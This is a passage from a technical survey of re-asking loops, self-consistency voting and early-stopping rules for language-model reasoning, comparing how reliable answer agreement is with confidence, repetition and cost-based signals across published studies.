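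Telling the reviewer to give its own answer before judging the proposed one did not help. In a check on four combinations of reviewer and author, reviewers kept 55% of their right answers with this instruction and 61% without it. The reviewers could already see the proposed solution in the prompt, and on mathematics they often skipped the step of answering first.

### Hiding the answer itself

Deleting an answer is the more reliable way to remove its influence, and several experiments have measured how accuracy changes when a script does this. Most of them study longer conversations, where each user message adds new information, so the results apply only partly to re-asking.

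In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used tasks that a user reveals piece by piece. They took finished conversations, replaced all the model's replies except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, the new reply succeeded in 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed (50.9%) and failed in 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded (14.7%), which raised the success rate from 69% to 75%.

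Some of these changes may have come just from running the model again. In a related test at temperature 0, Li and colleagues repeated 60 edits to single replies, and only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. The effect also varied by task and model. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 across all six kinds of task. They rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call software functions but fell by 0.133 on programming, where the deleted replies probably contained useful code. DeepSeek V3.2's scores fell by 0.149 on average.

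On a subset of 264 conversations, replacing each reply with a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by 0.069. Repeating the word until it filled the reply's original length raised them by 0.068, so the shorter prompt doesn't explain the gains.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, also found that deleting earlier replies recovered part of the accuracy that models lose when a GSM8K problem is given in pieces. In real conversations, they looked for cases where GPT-5.2 carried over something unwanted from an earlier reply, such as an invented fact or faulty code. A second model flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%). For the three most common types, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 flagged cases disappeared. This result is less surprising than it looks, because the mistakes were no longer there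 to carry over. In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 apologized that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although it had not written the replacement text.

The evidence that a fresh session improves review is weaker. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had a model look for errors in finished work without the conversation that produced it, and reported better results than from a review in the original session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalysed the data without one run of uncertain origin. The fresh session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. This small difference could easily be due to chance.

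If a re-asking loop hides the earlier answer, the prompt contains only the question. The second round is then an independent attempt, so a match means that two separate votes agree. The model can no longer repeat an answer just because it has seen it, but it also loses the help that a good earlier answer would have given as a hint.

Zhang and Shrestha's results suggest that this is a good trade, at least between different models. They had two models answer separately, then used a small classifier to pick one of the answers based on features such as token probabilities and response length. This takes two calls, the same as a review. It was 4.2 points more accurate than having the stronger model review the weaker one's answer, and 2.7 points more accurate than the reverse. But the classifier needs labelled questions to train on. A rule that needs no labels, picking the answer with the higher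 average token log-probability, was 3.7 points less accurate than the stronger model alone.

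## Why independent attempts can share the same wrong answer

Hiding the earlier answer stops the model from copying it, but both attempts still come from the same model, with the same knowledge and tendencies. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model that names aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal every time it answers, although the right answer is magnesium. The claim about aluminium appears on many blogs, so the model may have learned it in training.

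Two such attempts are independent in the sense that neither affects the other. They can still share a wrong answer if the model favors that answer, just as two rolls of a loaded die tend to show the same face.

### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan and colleagues call a mistake like this a self-consistent error. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. The greedy answer is a self-consistent error if it is wrong and all 15 samples mean the same thing. Two answers mean the same thing if each implies the other, which the researchers checked with a separate model.

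Qwen2.5-7B made 952 self-consistent errors on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 4,638 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. As models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 series, and from 1 to 70 billion in the Llama series, self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. Larger models therefore make fewer errors overall, but a second attempt is less likely to reveal the ones they make.

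A loop that stops when two answers match is exposed to many more errors than this strict definition counts. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, two samples will both contain it 64% of the time, but 15 samples will all contain it only about 4% of the time. However, the low temperature made the samples more alike, so a higher temperature would probably have given lower counts.

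In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) measured how far unanimous answers can be trusted on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company filings. Three models answered each question once greedily and then eight times at temperature 0.7. Qwen3-8B was unanimous on 82% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong, compared with 30% of its answers overall. Llama-3.1-8B was unanimous on only 36%, and about 15% of those answers were wrong, compared with 40% overall. Unanimity was more informative for Llama, the less accurate model, because it was unanimous less often. About 62% of Qwen's errors were unanimous, compared with 13% of Llama's. Wang estimates that 4–6% of the correctness labels are wrong, so some of the unanimous answers counted as errors may be correct.

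Changing the question between attempts doesn't remove these errors either. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions along with altered versions, such as paraphrases, translations and reordered options. About 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Keeping only the answers that scored at least 0.8 still lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, because about a third of the discarded answers were wrong.

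### Why some errors repeat and others scatter

A model that has learned something false tends to repeat the same wrong answer, while one that lacks the relevant knowledge has to guess, and its guesses vary. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found this pattern by comparing errors across different wordings of the same prompt. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, most errors persisted whatever the wording. On Med-HALT, a medical test, many more of the errors were random. Confusion between related ideas can also produce stable errors. For example, Tan and colleagues describe a model that always answers "new moon" when asked about the phase in which the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun, though the correct answer is "full moon."

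The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to make errors more repeatable. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took errors that assistants had made with high confidence and resampled each answer ten times at temperature 0.7. In 68.4% of cases, every sample contained the same invented name or fact. Variation among sampled answers was useful for detecting errors in the raw models but almost useless in the assistants.

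As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors recur across attempts. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) drew five answers per question on the American law school admission test. The small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35–45% of questions, and voting raised their scores by 4 to 5 points. GPT-5 had little left to gain, and voting corrected its answers to 18 of 1,037 questions without making any correct answer wrong.

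### The collision index

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. Suppose a model gives *n* wrong answers to a question, and *n*ₐ of them are the particular wrong answer *a*. The collision index is

*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

This is the probability that two wrong answers, drawn at random from the *n*, are the same. If a model gives five wrong answers, three of them 12 and two of them 15, then *C* = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. If all five are 12, *C* is 1.

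Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, using the same weights (the numbers learned in training), so Althoubi could test the effect of reasoning without changing the model. The full study collected 74,944 samples from eight models and modes on five tests, with eight samples per question at temperature 0.6. The table gives the average *C* for the two Qwen3 models. MMLU-Pro has ten-option questions from many subjects.

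| Test | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.509 | 0.379 | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| AIME | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| AMC | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.594 | 0.163 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.744 | 0.609 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.590 |

Wrong answers coincided far more often than chance in every mode. Random guesses among the wrong options would give 0.33 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.11 on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning raised *C* in all ten comparisons. Several of the differences are uncertain on their own, so the evidence is mainly that all ten are in the same direction.

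The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the two averages cover different questions. When Althoubi kept only the questions a model got wrong at least twice in both modes, *C* was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. One plausible reason, which the study didn't test, is that long reasoning removes careless slips, which differ from one attempt to the next, and leaves the errors that come from a false belief or a misread question.

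Reasoning also reduces the number of questions on which fewer than half of the samples are right, the only questions on which a vote is likely to fail. These made up 36.9% of questions on average with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. The reduction was largest on competition mathematics and smallest on GPQA-Diamond, where the 8B model went from 47.0% to 33.9%. The two effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500, where voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

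### What a match between independent answers is worth

The collision index makes it possible to calculate how much a match should raise confidence when the model can't see its earlier answer. Let *q* be the probability that one attempt at a question is right. Both attempts are right with probability *q*², and then they match. Both are wrong with probability (1 − *q*)², and then they match with probability *C*. The probability that a matching answer is right is therefore

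*q*² / (*q*² + (1 − *q*)² × *C*).

This is the odds formula for dependent rounds, with *q* replacing the keep rate *r* and (1 − *q*) × *C* replacing the wrong-repeat rate *s*. The table uses the lowest and highest values of *C* for reasoning from the previous table. The lowest is from AIME, and the highest is from both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

| *q* | Matching answer right, *C* = 0.193 | Matching answer right, *C* = 0.771 |
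|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Matching answers can be less likely to be right than a single answer. With *q* = 0.4 and *C* = 0.771, a single answer is right 40% of the time, but a matching one is right only 37% of the time. A match makes an answer more likely to be right only if *q* / (1 − *q*) is greater than *C*, so *q* must be above 0.44 when *C* is 0.771 and above 0.16 when *C* is 0.193. If all of a model's wrong answers to a question are identical, *q* must be above 0.5.

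A higher *C* doesn't necessarily make matches less reliable if accuracy rises too. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B answered 62.9% of questions correctly with reasoning and 50.8% without. With these figures and the two values of *C*, the formula gives a match a reliability of 0.79 with reasoning and 0.62 without.

These results are rough because the published values of *q* and *C* are averages, but the formula applies to a single question. Suppose that *C* is 0.771 for every question, and that *q* is 0.95 on half the questions and 0.25 on the other half. The formula gives 0.74 for the average *q* of 0.6, but only 69% of the matching answers are right. A match is right more than 99% of the time on the easy half and only 13% of the time on the hard half, and the script has no way to identify which half a question belongs to.

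The published average of *C* also gives a question with two wrong samples the same weight as one with eight. If wrong answers match more often on questions that the model usually gets wrong, the average will understate the risk.

### Agreement and accuracy on hard questions

Direct measurements avoid these assumptions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each participant sampled every assigned question 50 times at temperature 1. The table shows results on GPQA-Diamond as percentages, and "answer" there means the most common of the 50 responses to a question.

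| Model | Right overall | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52 | 62 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason in steps | 58 | 59 | 72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 77 | 52 |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other the most, but its high-agreement answers were right only 4 percentage points more often than its answers overall. Across all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was modest, between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match.

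Many errors persisted even though the participants wrote their own prompts. On 28% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question. Nobody recorded the exact model versions, but Ding repeated part of the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did, though the two models were equally accurate. Some of the questions may have ambiguous or wrong answer keys, which would make the models look worse than they are.

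Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of questions. The larger model's accuracy fell from 46% to 39%. Both models avoided option D whatever it contained. The samples are small, but shuffling the options between attempts requires no extra attempts. After shuffling, matching content is better evidence than a matching letter.

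*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) examined how voting affects individual questions. Two small models without long reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions 64 times each. A vote over the 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

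Both results arise because a vote returns the model's most common answer. If a model picks the right option 25% of the time and one wrong option 55% of the time, a vote over 64 answers is almost never right. Weak models' most common answer is wrong on most hard questions, so voting lowers accuracy slightly on most questions and raises it a lot on a few. The 56.6% is therefore less alarming than it may seem, because the model was already rarely right on many of those questions without voting.

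Bahuguna also grouped the questions by the share of the 64 answers that agreed. When at least 75% agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with about 30% at lower levels of agreement. Llama's was right only 28.6% of the time, slightly less than at lower levels, although only 35 questions were in its high-agreement group.

Bahuguna doesn't explain this failure. Althoubi attributes it to reasoning, but neither of Bahuguna's models is a reasoning model. The matching formula explains it at least partly. At Llama's accuracy of 27.3%, a match lowers confidence if *C* is above 0.38, which is only slightly higher than the 0.33 expected from guessing. The non-reasoning models in Althoubi's study had *C* values between 0.61 and 0.72 on the same questions. Qwen's accuracy was also low enough that a match would lower confidence if every question were equally hard. Its better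 result at high agreement therefore suggests that some of the questions were easy for it.

### Consistent models and medical mistakes

The GPT-4.1 results suggest that choosing the most consistent model is a poor way to get reliable answers. Ding found something similar in a small test of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on more questions than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet.

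Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied a different kind of consistency in ten leading models. They asked each model to produce something, such as a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is "none of the above", and then to solve or judge what it had produced. They compared each model's scores with how often it repeated mistakes from a collection of clinical errors confirmed by physicians.

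The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for differences in medical knowledge. They estimate that going from chance-level to perfect consistency would roughly triple the odds of a mistake. With only ten models, this is fairly weak evidence (*p* = 0.036), and it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes about that concept. The result is therefore relevant to choosing a model, but not to deciding whether to trust a particular repeated answer.

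### Whether a second model helps

Tan and colleagues tested whether existing methods could detect self-consistent errors. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, it scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples but 0.46 on self-consistent errors. Much of this drop follows from the definition, since semantic entropy detects errors by disagreement between samples, and self-consistent errors are selected because the samples agree. The score can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little between samples.

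A classifier that reads the model's internal activations scored higher on the same errors, at 0.79. Tan and colleagues then gave the question and answer to a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, trained another classifier on its activations, and combined the two classifiers' scores, which raised the result to 0.87. Larger second models helped more, as did models from a different family. The method needs labelled training questions and access to both models' activations, which rules out most commercial services.

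The idea works because different models often make different self-consistent errors. Qwen2.5-7B made 952 such errors on SciQ. Qwen2.5-14B shared 28.7% of them, and Llama-3.1-70B shared 15.9%. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-70B shared only 5.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors.

Other studies find much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. This overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although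 at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's stable errors, including those where the second model was right. The other two studies covered only cases where the models were wrong on the same question, and they used multiple-choice questions with few wrong options. A second model can therefore catch many errors by disagreeing, but its agreement is still weak evidence that an answer is right.

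The matching formula gives a rough estimate of the gain from using two different models. If each model is right 60% of the time, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, a matching answer is right 79% of the time. The figure was 74% for two attempts by one model with a *C* of 0.771. The 79% is probably too high, because different models tend to find the same questions hard. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova compared GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 pairings of a question with a type of alteration, so one question could count several times. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of these pairings, about 3.5 times the number expected if their errors were unrelated.

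## How agreement compares with other signals for stopping

Checking for agreement between rounds, or between different models, requires at least two complete answers. With a reasoning model, a script can also check for agreement within a single chain of reasoning. It interrupts the chain at intervals, makes the model answer from its reasoning so far, and ends the reasoning when several of these trial answers in a row match. This method aims to save tokens rather than correct errors, so the fair baseline is the accuracy the model reaches when it finishes the chain.

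Stopping earlier could save many reasoning tokens. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that five reasoning models wrote between 41% and 52% of their reasoning tokens after a trial answer first matched the final one.

### Matching trial answers: Dynasor and Answer Convergence

Fu, Chen and colleagues built this idea into Dynasor, a system for running reasoning models on a server (*Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, 2024).

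1. Let the model reason for a fixed number of tokens, such as 64.
2. Add the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and open an answer box, which the model fills in.
3. Record the trial answer, but ignore it if the model also wrote a word of hesitation such as "wait" or "hmm". Then delete the added text so that it can't affect the reasoning.
4. Calculate what share of the last *w* trial answers equal the latest one. Stop if the share reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise go back to step 1.

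If *w* is 5 and the last five answers are 12, 15, 15, 15 and 15, four of the five match, so the share is 0.8. Setting *w* to 3 and τ to 1 requires three identical answers in a row.

Fu and colleagues report saving up to 50% of computation with no loss of accuracy, a figure that also covers voting and search methods. In a case study on AMC 2023, the median chain was about 2,700 tokens long, but the model could typically give the right answer after 830. Finding that point required the answer key, which a script wouldn't have for a real question. Their theoretical argument shows only that a long enough run of matching trial answers makes it likely that the finished chain would end on the same answer, whether or not that answer is right.

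*Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) checks for agreement after each sentence of the model's reasoning. At each check, a script adds the marker that normally ends the reasoning and takes the model's most probable answer. It stops the reasoning once a set number of consecutive answers match.

They based the method on a study of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, in which they looked for the earliest sentence in the model's reasoning chain after which the answer never changed. If that was the seventh sentence of ten, the convergence ratio was 0.7. The ratio was most often close to 0 on NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions. It was around 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500 and around 0.9 on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024, so on hard questions the model used most of its chain before it settled on an answer. The ratio can only be calculated after the chain is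 finished, because until then the answer might still change.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers that Liu and Wang report with the full chain and then with the stopping rule.

| Model | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.6 → 12.4 | 81.0 → 81.0 | 91.0 → 67.0 | 56.7 → 13.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 35.0 → 38.4 | 89.4 → 87.6 | 91.0 → 55.0 | 73.3 → 13.3 |
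| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 20.6 → 22.4 | 78.6 → 69.2 | 79.0 → 56.0 | 40.0 → 16.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 50.4 → 54.4 | 90.6 → 86.2 | 91.0 → 65.0 | 56.7 → 16.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 41.6 → 43.0 | 96.8 → 89.0 | 98.0 → 59.0 | 76.7 → 20.0 |

This rule causes "little or no accuracy drop", in the words of Liu and Wang's abstract, only on the easiest questions. On MATH-500 it lowered every model's accuracy by at least 23 points. Liu and Wang acknowledge that the rule becomes less stable on harder tasks, and they offer a trained alternative, Learn-to-Stop, a small network that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer has reached its final value. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on MATH-500, Learn-to-Stop saved only 17% of the tokens, but accuracy fell by just one point.

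### How often the first stop is wrong

Min and colleagues compared an agreement rule for stopping with a confidence rule. They took finished reasoning chains from five models on five tests, extracted a trial answer after every reasoning step, and recorded where each rule would first have stopped. The agreement rule, which follows Dynasor, required three identical answers in a row. The confidence rule, from a method called DEER, stops if the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens is above 0.95. For example, it would not stop at an answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, because their geometric mean is 0.946.

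On average across all models and tests, the answer at the first stop was wrong 64% of the time with agreement as the stopping signal and 44% with confidence. The models would have answered some of those questions wrong even without stopping early, so the last column gives each model's error rate when it reasoned to the end.

| Model | Wrong at first stop, three matches | Wrong at first stop, confidence | Wrong after full reasoning |
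|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.7 | 48.6 | 42.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.3 | 36.9 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B | 69.3 | 51.6 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 58.3 | 38.5 | 18.3 |
| Average | 64.1 | 44.4 | 32.4 |

Stopping on agreement therefore raised the error rate by about 32 percentage points over full reasoning, and stopping on confidence raised it by about 12. The comparison is approximate because the first-stop rates exclude chains in which a rule never triggered.

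Min and colleagues also checked whether the model later reached the right answer in chains where a rule had stopped on a wrong one. It did so after 54.8% of wrong agreement stops and 42.4% of wrong confidence stops. Multiplying these figures by the error rates suggests that roughly 35% of all agreement stops and 19% of all confidence stops ended on a wrong answer that the model would later have corrected. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the most accurate model, had the most to lose from stopping early, since it would have corrected 66% of its wrong agreement stops.

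Min and colleagues varied the number of matching answers required to stop from one to eight, and the confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.97, using the 7-billion-parameter model on two of the tests. Neither rule had a setting that was both safe and worthwhile.

### Why trial answers match too early

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* traced some early matches to placeholder answers. In one chain, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave 37 at ten checks in a row. A rule requiring three matches would have stopped at token 256 and returned 37, but the finished chain reached the correct answer, 46.

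To test whether such answers reflected a belief the model already held, the researchers asked for a trial answer at the same point in two different wordings. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain, but only 16% of the time by the final third. An early trial answer therefore depends a good deal on how the request is worded, and repeating the same request can produce the same arbitrary answer.

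Two annotators reviewed 134 cases in which the trial answers agreed but were wrong. In 56.7% of them, the model had not yet settled on any answer, and in another 18.7%, the format of the request had distorted the answer. Only the remaining 24.6% were wrong answers that the model had settled on.

Requiring more matches before stopping helps, but the extra trial answers soon cancel out the tokens saved. The table shows how often stopping early returned an answer that the full chain later abandoned, and the share of tokens saved after counting those spent on trial answers.

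| Matches required | Stops on an answer the model later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8% |

With 12 matches required, there were 216 such stops. In 155 of them, finishing the chain would have replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and in 45 it would have led to another wrong answer. Only 16 stops preserved a right answer that the model would have lost.

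The researchers then tested 3,520 versions of the agreement rule against three standards they had set in advance. None met any of the standards on the questions reserved for choosing a rule. On the training questions, 478 had met at least one, so a study with a single set of questions could easily have reported success. Using the same procedure, the researchers found versions of DEER that met all three standards. At a saving of 28%, DEER lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, while the best agreement rule lowered it by 6 points.

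These results apply to agreement inside a chain, where each trial answer comes from a slightly longer piece of the same unfinished reasoning. In a re-asking loop, the model completes its reasoning in every round, so such placeholders should be much rarer. Both methods can still stop on a wrong answer if the model repeats it.

### PUMA: checking whether the reasoning has stopped moving

Min and colleagues propose PUMA, a method that looks at the reasoning before asking for an answer. It treats a step that repeats the previous one as a sign that the model may have finished.

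1. Divide the chain into steps at blank lines, merging very short paragraphs.
2. Use a small separate model to represent each step as a list of numbers, and measure how similar it is to the step before. A similarity above 0.35 marks the step as repetitive.
3. At a repetitive step, get a trial answer. Its confidence must be above 0.98.
4. Continue to the next repetitive step and get another trial answer. Stop if it is the same and its confidence has not dropped by more than 0.03.

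The small model learned to recognize repetition from about 700,000 examples, most written or labelled by other language models. For some models, PUMA can also stop without two matching answers as a fallback. After 50 steps, it ends the chain if repetition is sustained and an earlier trial answer had a confidence above 0.8.

The next table compares the methods when they were actually used to stop the reasoning. Each cell gives average accuracy over the five tests, followed by the percentage of tokens saved. A negative percentage means the method used more tokens than the full chain.

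| Model | Full chain | Answer Convergence | Dynasor | DEER | PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.0 | 35.1 (81.9) | 45.9 (36.6) | 57.9 (21.5) | 60.2 (35.6) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63.7 | 33.9 (83.1) | 63.6 (8.6) | 66.8 (11.9) | 64.6 (24.9) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.2 | 31.4 (85.6) | 63.6 (−2.4) | 67.6 (9.1) | 69.7 (22.3) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B | 64.3 | 21.9 (83.7) | 58.3 (−4.7) | 61.2 (−30.7) | 64.7 (20.1) |
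| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 81.7 | 23.2 (90.9) | 79.7 (3.0) | 81.3 (22.4) | 82.5 (28.2) |

Answer Convergence saved the most tokens by far, but it lost between 23 and 59 points of accuracy. Dynasor lost less accuracy, partly because it stopped later, but on two models its trial answers used more tokens than stopping early saved. DEER had the same problem in one extreme case, raising the Nemotron model's average on GPQA-Diamond from about 7,000 tokens per question to 29,000.

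PUMA has the best balance of accuracy and token savings in this table, saving 26.2% of tokens on average. Its small gains in accuracy are less certain, because the average gives each 30-question AIME exam as much weight as the 675 questions of OlympiadBench. For the 7-billion-parameter model, most of the 2.2-point gain comes from three more correct answers on AIME. If every question counts equally, PUMA lowered that model's accuracy by about 0.8 points, which is still a modest loss for saving a third of the tokens.

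Agreement is useful as one part of the rule. When Min and colleagues removed the agreement condition with the same model, accuracy fell by 2.9 points. It fell by 4.1 points when they removed the check for repetitive steps, and by 6.5 when they removed the confidence condition.

### Signals from the model's internals and from the end of the chain

A stopping rule can also use information outside the answer, such as the model's internal states. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trains a classifier on these states to estimate whether each intermediate answer is correct, and stops when the estimate passes a threshold. Learn-to-Stop instead learns when an answer becomes final. Both methods need access to the model's activations.

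A signal that takes much less compute is whether the model finishes its reasoning within a token limit. In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 200 old AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished its reasoning on 56.5% of them, and 96.5% of those answers were right. When it hit the limit, only 11.5% were right. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it finished 11 and got all of them right, and it got none of the other 19 right.

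Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a chain that runs out of tokens usually hasn't stated an answer. The experiment also used greedy decoding, and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are prone to endless loops. The result is still useful for re-asking. If round 1 ended at the token limit, the script should treat any number it extracted as unreliable and not use it as a hint.

### Weighing another revision against its cost

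None of these rules depends on how much a better answer is worth. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, weigh the possible improvement from each revision against the money it costs. Under this approach, the script should continue only while the expected improvement is worth more than the cost.

Let *x* be the score of the best version so far, from 0 to 1, *β* the value in dollars of a perfect score, and *d* the cost of one revision. If the script has made *k* revisions, the value of its position is

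*V*ₖ(*x*) = max{ *βx*, −*d* + E[*V*ₖ₊₁(*x*′)] },

where *x*′ is the best score after the next revision and E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the script gets by stopping now. The second is what it can expect by paying for another revision and then continuing in the best way. At the maximum number of revisions it has to stop, so the value there is simply *βx*, and the earlier values follow by working backwards.

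This could produce a different threshold for every round, but Hammar and colleagues prove that a single one is enough under two conditions. A higher score now must not lead to a lower score later, and the expected gain must shrink as the score rises. The script always keeps the best version, so the score never falls. Once it is high enough to stop, it will also be high enough in every later round. Looking one revision ahead is then sufficient, and the script should stop when

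*β* × (expected gain in score) ≤ *d*.

A revision by Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about $0.01 in the tests. If a perfect score is worth $1, another revision is worth its cost if it is expected to raise the score by more than 0.01. If a perfect score is worth only $0.10, the expected gain must be more than 0.1.

To estimate the gains, they had Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini revise code for 50 programming tasks over ten iterations. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four iterations, while the cost rose at a steady rate. They then set thresholds from these data and tested them on 50 new tasks with four values of *β*. In all 12 combinations of model and *β*, the threshold balanced score and cost better than fixed limits of one to six iterations and an adaptive rule from earlier work.

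A bad revision does much less harm here than in re-asking a question, because the script tests the new code after each iteration. Code that fails scores 0, and code that passes scores higher the less time and memory it uses. A bad revision costs a cent or less and can't replace a better version. A re-asking loop has no tests and normally returns its latest answer, so a bad revision can make the final answer worse. MarkovScale is closer to re-asking, since it has to rely on estimated probabilities of being right.

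The same arithmetic still helps in deciding whether to use a loop at all. Suppose a second round raises accuracy from 60% to 65% on a labelled sample and costs $0.02 per question. Each additional right answer then costs $0.02 / 0.05 = $0.40, so the second round is worth running if a right answer is worth more than that. If the second round lowers accuracy on the sample, it isn't worth running, whatever it costs.

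### Stopping when the text barely changes

Essays, summaries and abstracts have no short final answer to compare, and two versions are rarely identical, so *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* measures how much of the text changed. It counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one version into the next, and divides by the length of the longer version. Its stopping rule requires two revisions in a row that each change less than 2% of the characters and change the word count by less than 3%.

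In one experiment, GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each. At temperature 0, the first revision changed 5.9% of the text on average and the tenth only 0.03%. All 50 abstracts met the stopping rule, on average after one or two revisions at temperature 0 and two or three at the default temperature. The prompt probably contributed to this, because it included instructions to leave good sentences alone and avoid needless paraphrase.

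A small edit can still reverse the meaning. Replacing "increases" with "decreases" in a 1,200-character abstract changes only two characters, less than 0.2% of the text, and leaves the word count the same, so the rule would treat the two versions as equivalent. It would be even less suitable for a worked solution, where one changed digit can decide whether the answer is right.

Stability also doesn't show that the text is good. The researchers tested quality separately by having Gemini 3.5 Flash compare three versions each of ten abstracts. It preferred the tenth revision to both the original and the first revision every time, and it found no change of meaning. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the judge is another language model. The comparison also gives little evidence about the quality of the version at which the rule would have stopped.

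### Stopping on the model's own verdict

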